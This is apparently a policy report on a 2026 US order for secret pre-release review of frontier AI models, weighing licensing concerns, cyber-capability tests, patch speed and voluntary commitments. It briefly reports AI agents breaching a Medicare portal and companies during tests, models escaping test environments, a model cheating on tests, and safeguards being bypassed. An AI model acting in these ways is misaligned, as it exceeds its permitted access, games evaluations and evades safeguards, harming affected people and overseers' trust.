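People who agree on little else have made this charge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that Trump's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" looked set to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

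Adam Conner made the longest case from the left in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepted that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that the June controls may have been legitimate. But he worried that secret criteria let a president reward friends. As a hypothetical, he said officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, though he gave no evidence that anything like this had happened. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

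The administration responds that companies choose to take part. PBS reported that when Trump signed the order, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it said would chill free speech and innovation. It defended the secrecy in the October letter, arguing that disclosure could gravely damage national security. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the benchmark, because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold.

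It is less convincing for the framework's procedures, which dozens of company employees may already have read. On 9 September, more than two dozen groups, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accepted that he might have good reason to withhold some portions, but they wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They warned that sharing these only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source labs.

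### Four elements of a licence

An ordinary licence has four elements: a standard to meet, a requirement to get permission, a penalty for acting without it, and a route of appeal. A driver must pass a test and hold a licence, can be fined for driving without one, and can appeal if it is taken away.

The NSA's threshold and the leaked definition determine which models the government looks at, but neither specifies what a model has to do to pass, as a licensing standard would. The Next Web argued that the classified tests and undisclosed thresholds create a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Participating companies know more than the public, but if Nolan's source is right about the undefined terms, even they have little to measure a model against.

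In June Anthropic legally needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to its two models. OpenAI had no such duty, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5.6 was launching in a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The company expected similar requests to continue, since in its announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown (2026), it looked forward to "a repeatable process for future model releases". The 28 messages show that officials continued to decide who could have models early. But clearing a bank to try a model early is different from approving its public release, and the index contains nothing on public release. Protect Democracy's complaint cites no compulsory restriction after June, though the group had every reason to mention one.

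Nobody has reported a penalty in the framework itself. The threat comes from the export controls that Kessler mentioned to Congress in July. Conner called their use against Anthropic an "implicit threat for all future frontier AI models", and a sensible company would treat it as one. But the consequences of skipping the review are less predictable than the fine for driving without a licence, because a developer would face export controls only if officials chose to impose them, relying on an untested legal theory. No developer is known to have refused the review since August.

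The framework has no known route of appeal, and a company would get little help from the courts in challenging the order, an export control or an informal request. Strictly speaking, this makes the system less like licensing, but it leaves a company that officials turn down worse off, because most licensing laws would at least give it reasons and a hearing.

"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes what happened to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and July, when their release depended on official approval. For the framework itself, the evidence supports the narrower claim that the government helps decide who gets early access to a covered model. Publishing the seven pages would show what officials ask of developers, but the consequences of refusing will stay unknown until a developer refuses.

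### How a regulation would have differed

If an agency had issued the framework as a regulation, it would normally have had to take public comments on a draft, cite the statute authorizing the rule, answer the important objections and explain its final choices. A small company that makes open-weight models could have objected to their exclusion, and a court could have struck down the rule if the agency had ignored the objection.

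The Office of the National Cyber Director used this procedure in March 2026, when it published *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), a proposed regulation on how it would handle requests for its records, and invited public comment. Seven months later, it refused Protect Democracy's request for records in full.

The administration did not necessarily break the law by skipping these steps. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts policy statements that bind nobody, as well as military and foreign affairs functions, so calling the framework voluntary also gives the government a legal defence. If a judge found that developers needed permission in practice, the government would have to point to a statute and explain why it had not consulted the public. Another provision protects people from unpublished rules that should have appeared in the Federal Register, unless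 they knew the terms. It might help a small developer that was never briefed, but not the companies at the August meeting.

The best argument against a full rulemaking is that it often takes a year or more, and the order allowed 60 days. But the government can publish a voluntary document without a rulemaking. NIST released two public drafts of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework before publishing the final version in January 2023.

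A binding version would also need a statute, as some members of Congress have pointed out. On 4 August five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration about its handling of the Anthropic and OpenAI releases (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In the letter, which Adam Schiff posted on his Senate website (U.S. Senate, 2026), they warned that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, because customers might fear losing access suddenly or find that American labs had made their models too cautious to be useful. The senators wrote that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework" (MeriTalk). Two Democratic senators wrote again in October to ask how much influence the industry had had over the framework (Gold, *Democrats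 press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

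## Evidence on security gains and costs to innovation

The framework delays a model's release so that the government, and later some companies, can prepare for it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how well current models can attack a network and how much software people can repair in that time. Researchers measured both in 2026. The drawbacks of the delay are harder to quantify.

### Tests of hacking ability

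The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Each task tests a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

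A real intrusion requires many of these skills in sequence, so AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

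AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives a score for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

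| Model | Weights | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 steps on average, no complete takeover |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed | 22 steps on average, complete takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | Complete takeover in 6 of 10 attempts |
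| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 steps on average, complete takeover in 1 of 10 attempts |

The joint test of Kimi K3 also used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Given a flaw, the model has to trigger the faulty code, then read and write memory it should not be able to reach, and finally make the browser run code of the attacker's choice. The most capable models reached the last stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so their scores show what an attacker could do after getting around those safeguards.

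AISI has also tried to express progress as a single number, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, this length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate that would make it almost six times longer in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed too well for the task set to measure. The set has only six tasks longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

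These results are good evidence that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it access, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same to a large bank. The test ranges have no defenders or security software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the target, and a well-run network may not have one.

Some scores are probably too low, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it hit the token limit and a well-funded attacker could let it run longer. Other scores may be too high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that Z.ai's next model violated instructions in tests by the security company Irregular.

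The NSA's classified benchmark is likely to have similar problems. The two results for Mythos Preview are also a concern for anyone setting a threshold. Complete takeovers rose from three to six when AISI tested a later version of the model, though part of the rise may be chance because ten attempts is a small sample. If a developer gives officials an early version for 30 days and keeps improving it, the public could get a more dangerous model than the one officials tested. This is presumably why the leaked terms of the framework call for a nearly launch-ready version.

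### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's count averages about 9,500 flaws every 30 days, but the pace rose during the year. Google's researchers counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI tools account for most of the increase.

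VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026 by then, equal to about 1.4% of the flaws published in the same period. The list counts flaws of any age that the company newly learned attackers were using, so the percentage is not the chance that attackers will use a new flaw.

The number of attacks can also grow while the percentage stays steady. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. If the November total uses the same definition, VulnCheck added almost 870 in the next four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. Some of those may be attacks from the first half that became known later.

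Estimates of how soon attackers use a flaw after its publication range from three days to nine months. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days in the third quarter of 2026, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week. Garrity found a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, found a median of 272 days.

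The three counts measure different things. Rapid7 looked at 43 severe flaws that attackers had just begun to use. Heaton used 1,656 entries from CISA's catalogue, which includes many old flaws that attackers picked up late. He found that 30% had confirmed exploitation within 30 days of publication and 47% only after more than a year. So defenders face quick attacks on a fairly small number of new flaws, as well as later attacks on a large stock of old flaws that often already have patches.

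Attackers quickly exploited a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more had joined in by the end of the week. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, which can reveal the flaw that the patch corrects. If so, once a patch is published, users need to install it before attackers can find and exploit the flaw.

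### Thirty days against the pace of repair

Defenders are usually slower than attackers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that the credit-rating company Moody's found organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and 107 days to patch other flaws. The data are from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so organisations may be faster now.

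Suppose officials find a serious software flaw on their first day with a new model, and the software's maker publishes a patch ten days later. Users then have 20 days to install it before trusted partners get the model. If the public release follows 13 days after that, as it did with GPT-5.6, users will have had 33 days to install the patch. At the patching pace Moody's measured, more than half of them would still be exposed.

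Thirty days is more realistic for writing a patch than for getting everyone to install it. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic says that for flaws it reports from January 2027, it will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix severe ones before it makes them public, and 45 days to fix others. Its reason is that flaws no longer stay private for 90 days, because other models increasingly find the same ones. Anthropic accepts that some repairs will take longer, including those that require a change to a technical standard and those in critical infrastructure, which is the June order's main priority for protection.

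The government can still use 30 days to find out roughly how dangerous a model is, warn the makers of the most important software, and get emergency patches for a few of the worst flaws. It cannot do much about the thousands of other flaws that turn up in the same month.

Most of the figures support the less well-known half of the order, its instructions to federal agencies. CISA's three-day deadline for the most urgent patches fits the speed of the attacks that Rapid7 recorded, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends a similar ranking by risk to companies that have so far relied on severity scores. But CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws has gaps. VulnCheck, which runs vulnerable machines to observe attacks, recorded attacks using 61 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

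### What early access has fixed so far

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is the closest thing to a trial of the order's approach, though it gave them much longer than 30 days.

By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026). A separate public ledger tracks what happened to some of these flaws. Garrity counted 217 entries marked as fixed, only 15 more than in early September (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The software's maintainers had received another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).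 On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they received.

That percentage probably understates the progress on patching. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November, so maintainers may have had many of the reports for only a few weeks. Anthropic later reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The ledger also covers only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Even so, 12% is low almost eight months after the project began.

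The main shortage is people who can check the reports. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, looked at 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described real but minor ones. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so more volunteers can help.

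Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems in the same period. These problems may have been easier, but a company can also repair its own systems without waiting for an overworked volunteer. Early access is therefore likely to help large software companies and banks most. A rural hospital depends on its suppliers to write patches and on a small staff to install them.

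Garrity thinks the dangers of AI-assisted discovery have been exaggerated. By mid-2026 he had found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and humans still chose the targets. Both results are evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. But the exploitation rate could also be low because defenders found and patched the flaws first.

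### Open-weight models a few months behind

A review before release can delay access to a model's capabilities only until someone publishes a similar model that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on AISI's shorter tasks. On the cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had more of the shorter tasks and trusted the comparison based on them more.

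Other tests point to a longer lag in general ability. CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier overall.

AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, Kimi K3's failure to produce any full exploits on ExploitBench suggested that open models might take a long time to catch up. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

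Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. But CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 that month and rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The Anthropic team used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Someone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

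The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. This is a fair point against claims of an emergency, but weak evidence of safety, because people can run an open model on their own computers, where no company logs their prompts, and investigators may never learn which model wrote an exploit.

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and the June order could not make a Chinese company submit one. If an open model will match a new American one in five months whatever Washington does, a 30-day period in which only the government has the American model uses up about a fifth of the defenders' head start. The loss would be smaller if open-weight developers catch up partly by training on a released model's answers, because the delay would then slow them too.

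### Harm before a model is released

The review also comes too late for some accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

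Other developers have had similar problems. Moody's described containment failures, in which a model escapes its test environment, at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Record, Google said in September that Gemini had breached three companies during a security test. Moody's had found no public record of attackers running a comparable campaign on that scale. So far, some of the most striking autonomous intrusions have happened while companies were testing or using their own models.

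The June order does little about accidents of this kind because it sets no conditions for using an unreleased model inside the company or connecting it to the internet during tests. A company could use a model internally for months before the 30 days begin, and the framework would never apply to a powerful model kept for the company's own staff. The government would do more by asking companies to isolate models strictly during tests and to report promptly when something goes wrong.

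### The case against review

Critics of review argue that a developer earns nothing from a finished model while waiting to release it, and that a competitor that skips a voluntary review can sell first. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the June restrictions as a threat to American innovation that could give Chinese rivals a victory in developing competing models and selling them abroad.

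Large companies can also handle a review more easily. A start-up with one product and a few months of cash would struggle to keep experts in Washington, as OpenAI did, and might not know whom to contact. A review that treats every company alike would therefore still favour incumbents.

The political argument is more serious because it does not depend on how long the review takes. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Loesel (2026) argued that an official who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions. The first demand might be reasonable, such as safeguards against building cyberweapons, but a later administration might ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

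Loesel gives the example of China, where the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public chatbots in 2023. Regulators had designed the system as a light check after a product's launch, but they later began to withhold approval until a model reflected "core socialist values", which turned registration into a licensing requirement.

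American courts and elections put limits on officials that Chinese companies cannot count on, so the comparison is limited. Loesel was also writing in May about reports of a compulsory review. He favoured voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release, which is close to what Trump signed. But the events of June support his worry about leverage. The order ruled out reading it as authority for licensing, yet within weeks officials were approving OpenAI's customers by name.

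### The case for a predictable review

Supporters of a formal review can cite the same events. The lack of clear rules did not protect companies from interference. Anthropic lost two models in an afternoon under an untested legal theory, and so did its customers. A published standard with a fixed deadline would let developers plan launches and let customers build on a model without fearing that it might become unavailable.

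A rule that applied to every developer would also remove the disadvantage of cooperating, since none could get a month ahead of its rivals by refusing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

Small developers might gain most from written rules, since they have the fewest contacts in government, but only if the rules are simple and the reviewers are quick. Technical standards in this field also soon become outdated. By the spring of 2026, AISI's tasks could no longer measure the best models properly, so a threshold that Congress or an agency fixed in January might be meaningless by the summer. Supporters of written rules would need a standard that officials can update often without making it unpredictable again, which is difficult to write.

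### What the delays have cost

Loesel's article is an argument without data on costs, as is much of the case on the other side. The clearest figures are the lengths of the delays. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after its preview. Both delays were shorter than the order's 30-day maximum, though OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month beforehand.

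Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so the lag of those models gives a rough idea of how much of its lead over China an American company could lose in a full 30 days. If the lag is four to eight months and Chinese developers lose no time, the company would give up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead. It would lose less if it spent the same 30 days on safety tests it was going to run anyway.

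A delay could hurt a company much more in competition with other American companies than with Chinese ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026 with similar hacking abilities, so delaying one of them by a month could have eliminated its lead. Domestic competition is therefore a stronger reason to object to a voluntary review than competition with China, but it is also a reason to make any review apply to every company.

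Customers' losses are harder to measure. Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit before a court had assessed its losses. The June cases also do not show that customers moved to Chinese models, as the five Democratic senators had feared in August. Sales figures from before and after June would be better evidence if the effect of the restrictions could be separated from the appeal of cheaper models. The price difference is large. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

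Open-weight developers fear losing customers to closed models that officials have examined. This is still a prediction, but it is plausible because a hospital or bank that wants to avoid blame may well choose an examined model.

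## How long orders last and how well voluntary promises are kept

A developer deciding how much to rely on the June 2026 order has to guess how long it will last and whether rivals will keep promises that nobody can enforce. There is some evidence on both questions. Biden's main AI order lasted 448 days, and researchers have scored 16 companies on how well they kept their promises to his White House.

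### What survived Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. It filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, compared with three for the June order, and mostly assigned tasks to officials. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct and applying mainly to the government.

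By January 2025 agencies had reported finishing all the tasks due in the first year, and cancelling an instruction does not undo finished work. Three days after the revocation, Trump's Executive Order 14179 told officials to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The main products fared differently:

| Product | What it was | What happened to it |
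|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on large training runs | A duty on companies under the Defense Production Act | Ended with the order |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | A budget office memorandum of March 2024 | A new memorandum replaced it in April 2025 but kept chief AI officers and inventories |
| Guidance on generative AI and secure software | Voluntary NIST documents of July 2024 | Stayed available after the revocation |
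| AI Safety Institute | An office inside NIST | Still exists, under its third name |
| Agreements to test new models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Officials renegotiated them, and three more developers signed |

The first of these is the only one that forced private companies to do anything, and the only one that ended outright. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting regulation in time, Trump would probably have needed a second rulemaking to repeal it, which could have kept the reporting duty in force for months.

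The order gave NIST 270 days to write its documents, along with guidelines on red-teaming, but no company ever had to follow them. A developer that had built its testing around them therefore had no reason to stop when the order was revoked on 20 January. The inventories survived because Congress had also required them in a 2022 statute, so Trump could rewrite the instructions for them but could not drop the requirement.

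### The testing centre

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed the order. No statute created it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The centre has outlasted the order, but it is poorly funded and has lacked stable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST now also runs the centre.

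Two former officials also told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. Congress could settle some of this by writing the centre's duties and budget into law. Until it does, a president can change the centre's name, leadership and priorities without anyone else's approval.

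### How long orders usually last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied orders that presidents issued between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an order will end in a given period and can include orders still in force when the data stopped. She examined both fixed features of each order and political conditions that changed over time.

Her results fit the idea that presidents revoke orders they disagree with. An order is more likely to be revoked once the other party wins the White House. It is less likely to be revoked if it was signed while that party controlled part of Congress, perhaps because such orders tend to be more moderate.

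Political scientists later extended the data to January 2021, bringing the total to nearly 6,500 orders. About 74% of the non-ceremonial orders had never been revoked. Some orders had results that would be hard to reverse, such as orders to sell land, move an office or release secret documents. Presidents had revoked 21% of these and 30% of the rest.

On average, an order had an estimated 11% chance of ending during the next full presidential term. A new president from the other party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points, and one-party control of the government when the order was signed raised it by about 3.

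One of their cases shows why some revocations achieve little. In 2015 an order by Barack Obama recalled grenade launchers, tracked armoured vehicles and other surplus military equipment from police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this didn't change what the police received in practice, partly because the Defense Department had chosen to destroy most of the returned equipment.

Most of the June order would be easy to reverse by comparison. A new president could close the clearinghouse or withdraw the framework in a day. But patches that agencies and hospitals had already installed would stay in place, and the NSA would keep what it had learned from testing models.

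The 74% figure overstates how durable orders are because it accounts only for formal revocation. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described them as obsolete or inactive, so they had formally remained in force long after they stopped mattering. Modern orders are also easier to undo. More than half of the orders issued before the early 1950s had results that were hard to reverse, compared with only about a fifth of those issued since Reagan's time.

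An average over 80 years is also a poor guide to any one order. Many of the orders studied set pay rates or reserved land, and few were as politically prominent as an AI policy. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 while Republicans controlled the House. Based on the statistics, that should have helped the order last, but it did not. The president signed the June order while his party controlled both chambers, which should make it slightly more vulnerable.

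Thrower wrote on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, that her article covers pressures from outside the executive branch and that researchers still need to study whether the way officials draft an order affects how long it survives.

### A statute that keeps expiring

An ordinary statute has a large advantage over an order because it stays in force until Congress repeals it. But passing a statute takes longer than issuing an order, and Congress gives some statutes an expiry date. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, was slow to pass and has an expiry date.

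The House first passed a bill of this kind in April 2012, but Congress did not enact the law until December 2015. Trump signed the June order 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Under the act, a bank that spots a malicious website can send the address to other companies and to the government, which can pass it on to their machines automatically. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies sharing in this way get protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and that public-records laws do not cover what they share. They must remove personal details first. Congress gave these provisions a ten-year life, and since then it has renewed them only for months at a time:

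- **30 September 2025:** The ten years ran out and the protections lapsed.
- **12 November 2025:** Congress extended the act to 30 January 2026 without changing its terms, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).
- **30 January 2026:** The act expired again, as Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) records.
- **3 February 2026:** Trump signed an extension to 30 September. It applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley.
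- **2 September 2026:** The stopgap bill that extended the Defense Production Act became law and moved this act's expiry to 11 December as well, a change described by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

On 5 December 2026, the act had six days left. The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension of it, but the Senate version does not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to include the extension, arguing that AI tools had greatly shortened the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

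Few politicians oppose the act itself. The Trump administration wants a straightforward renewal, and a House committee voted unanimously last year to extend a revised version to 2035. The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

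The expiry date gives Paul much of his leverage. Opponents can end a statute that is about to expire just by delaying its renewal, whereas repealing a permanent one takes majorities in both chambers. An executive order doesn't need renewal, because it stays in force until a president acts against it.

The lapses seem to have done little damage so far. The Congressional Research Service had warned that companies might share less threat information and that the market for outside cybersecurity services might even collapse. But Computer Weekly judged that the 2025 lapse had a limited effect on sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from joining in. These accounts are weak evidence of what a long lapse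 would do, since companies had good reason to expect a renewal.

The short extensions have also delayed updates to the act, which does not mention AI. Daniel wants Congress to add definitions covering threats such as distillation attacks, but Congress has spent more than a year arguing over whether to renew the existing text.

### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangers such as hacking, share information about risks, protect model weights and develop ways to label AI-generated images and audio. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Because the commitments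 did not depend on Executive Order 14110, its revocation left them in place.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

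The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored lowest with 13.3%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

Companies scored poorly in several areas that matter for cyber defence. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements. Half the companies scored nothing for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 11 of the 16 scored zero for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with their other results, in which just three companies reached two points out of three.

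The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but it is inflated because companies that made no image or sound models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company's actual conduct could be better or worse. A developer might guard its weights carefully but say nothing about it, since describing the defences could help a thief. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence. A score can also overstate a company's conduct. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

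The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but any company trying to sell a product would do that. The White House never set up a way to monitor progress, so nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they made the commitments.

Other reviews are broadly consistent with these findings. *MIT Technology Review* questioned the first seven companies in 2024 and, according to Wang and colleagues, found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company a grade above C+ in its July 2025 AI Safety Index, though the index grades safety practices in general, not whether companies kept these promises.

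### Voluntary testing agreements

Testing agreements are more specific than the 2023 commitments, because each gives a government body access to a developer's models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can examine models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models still unreleased.

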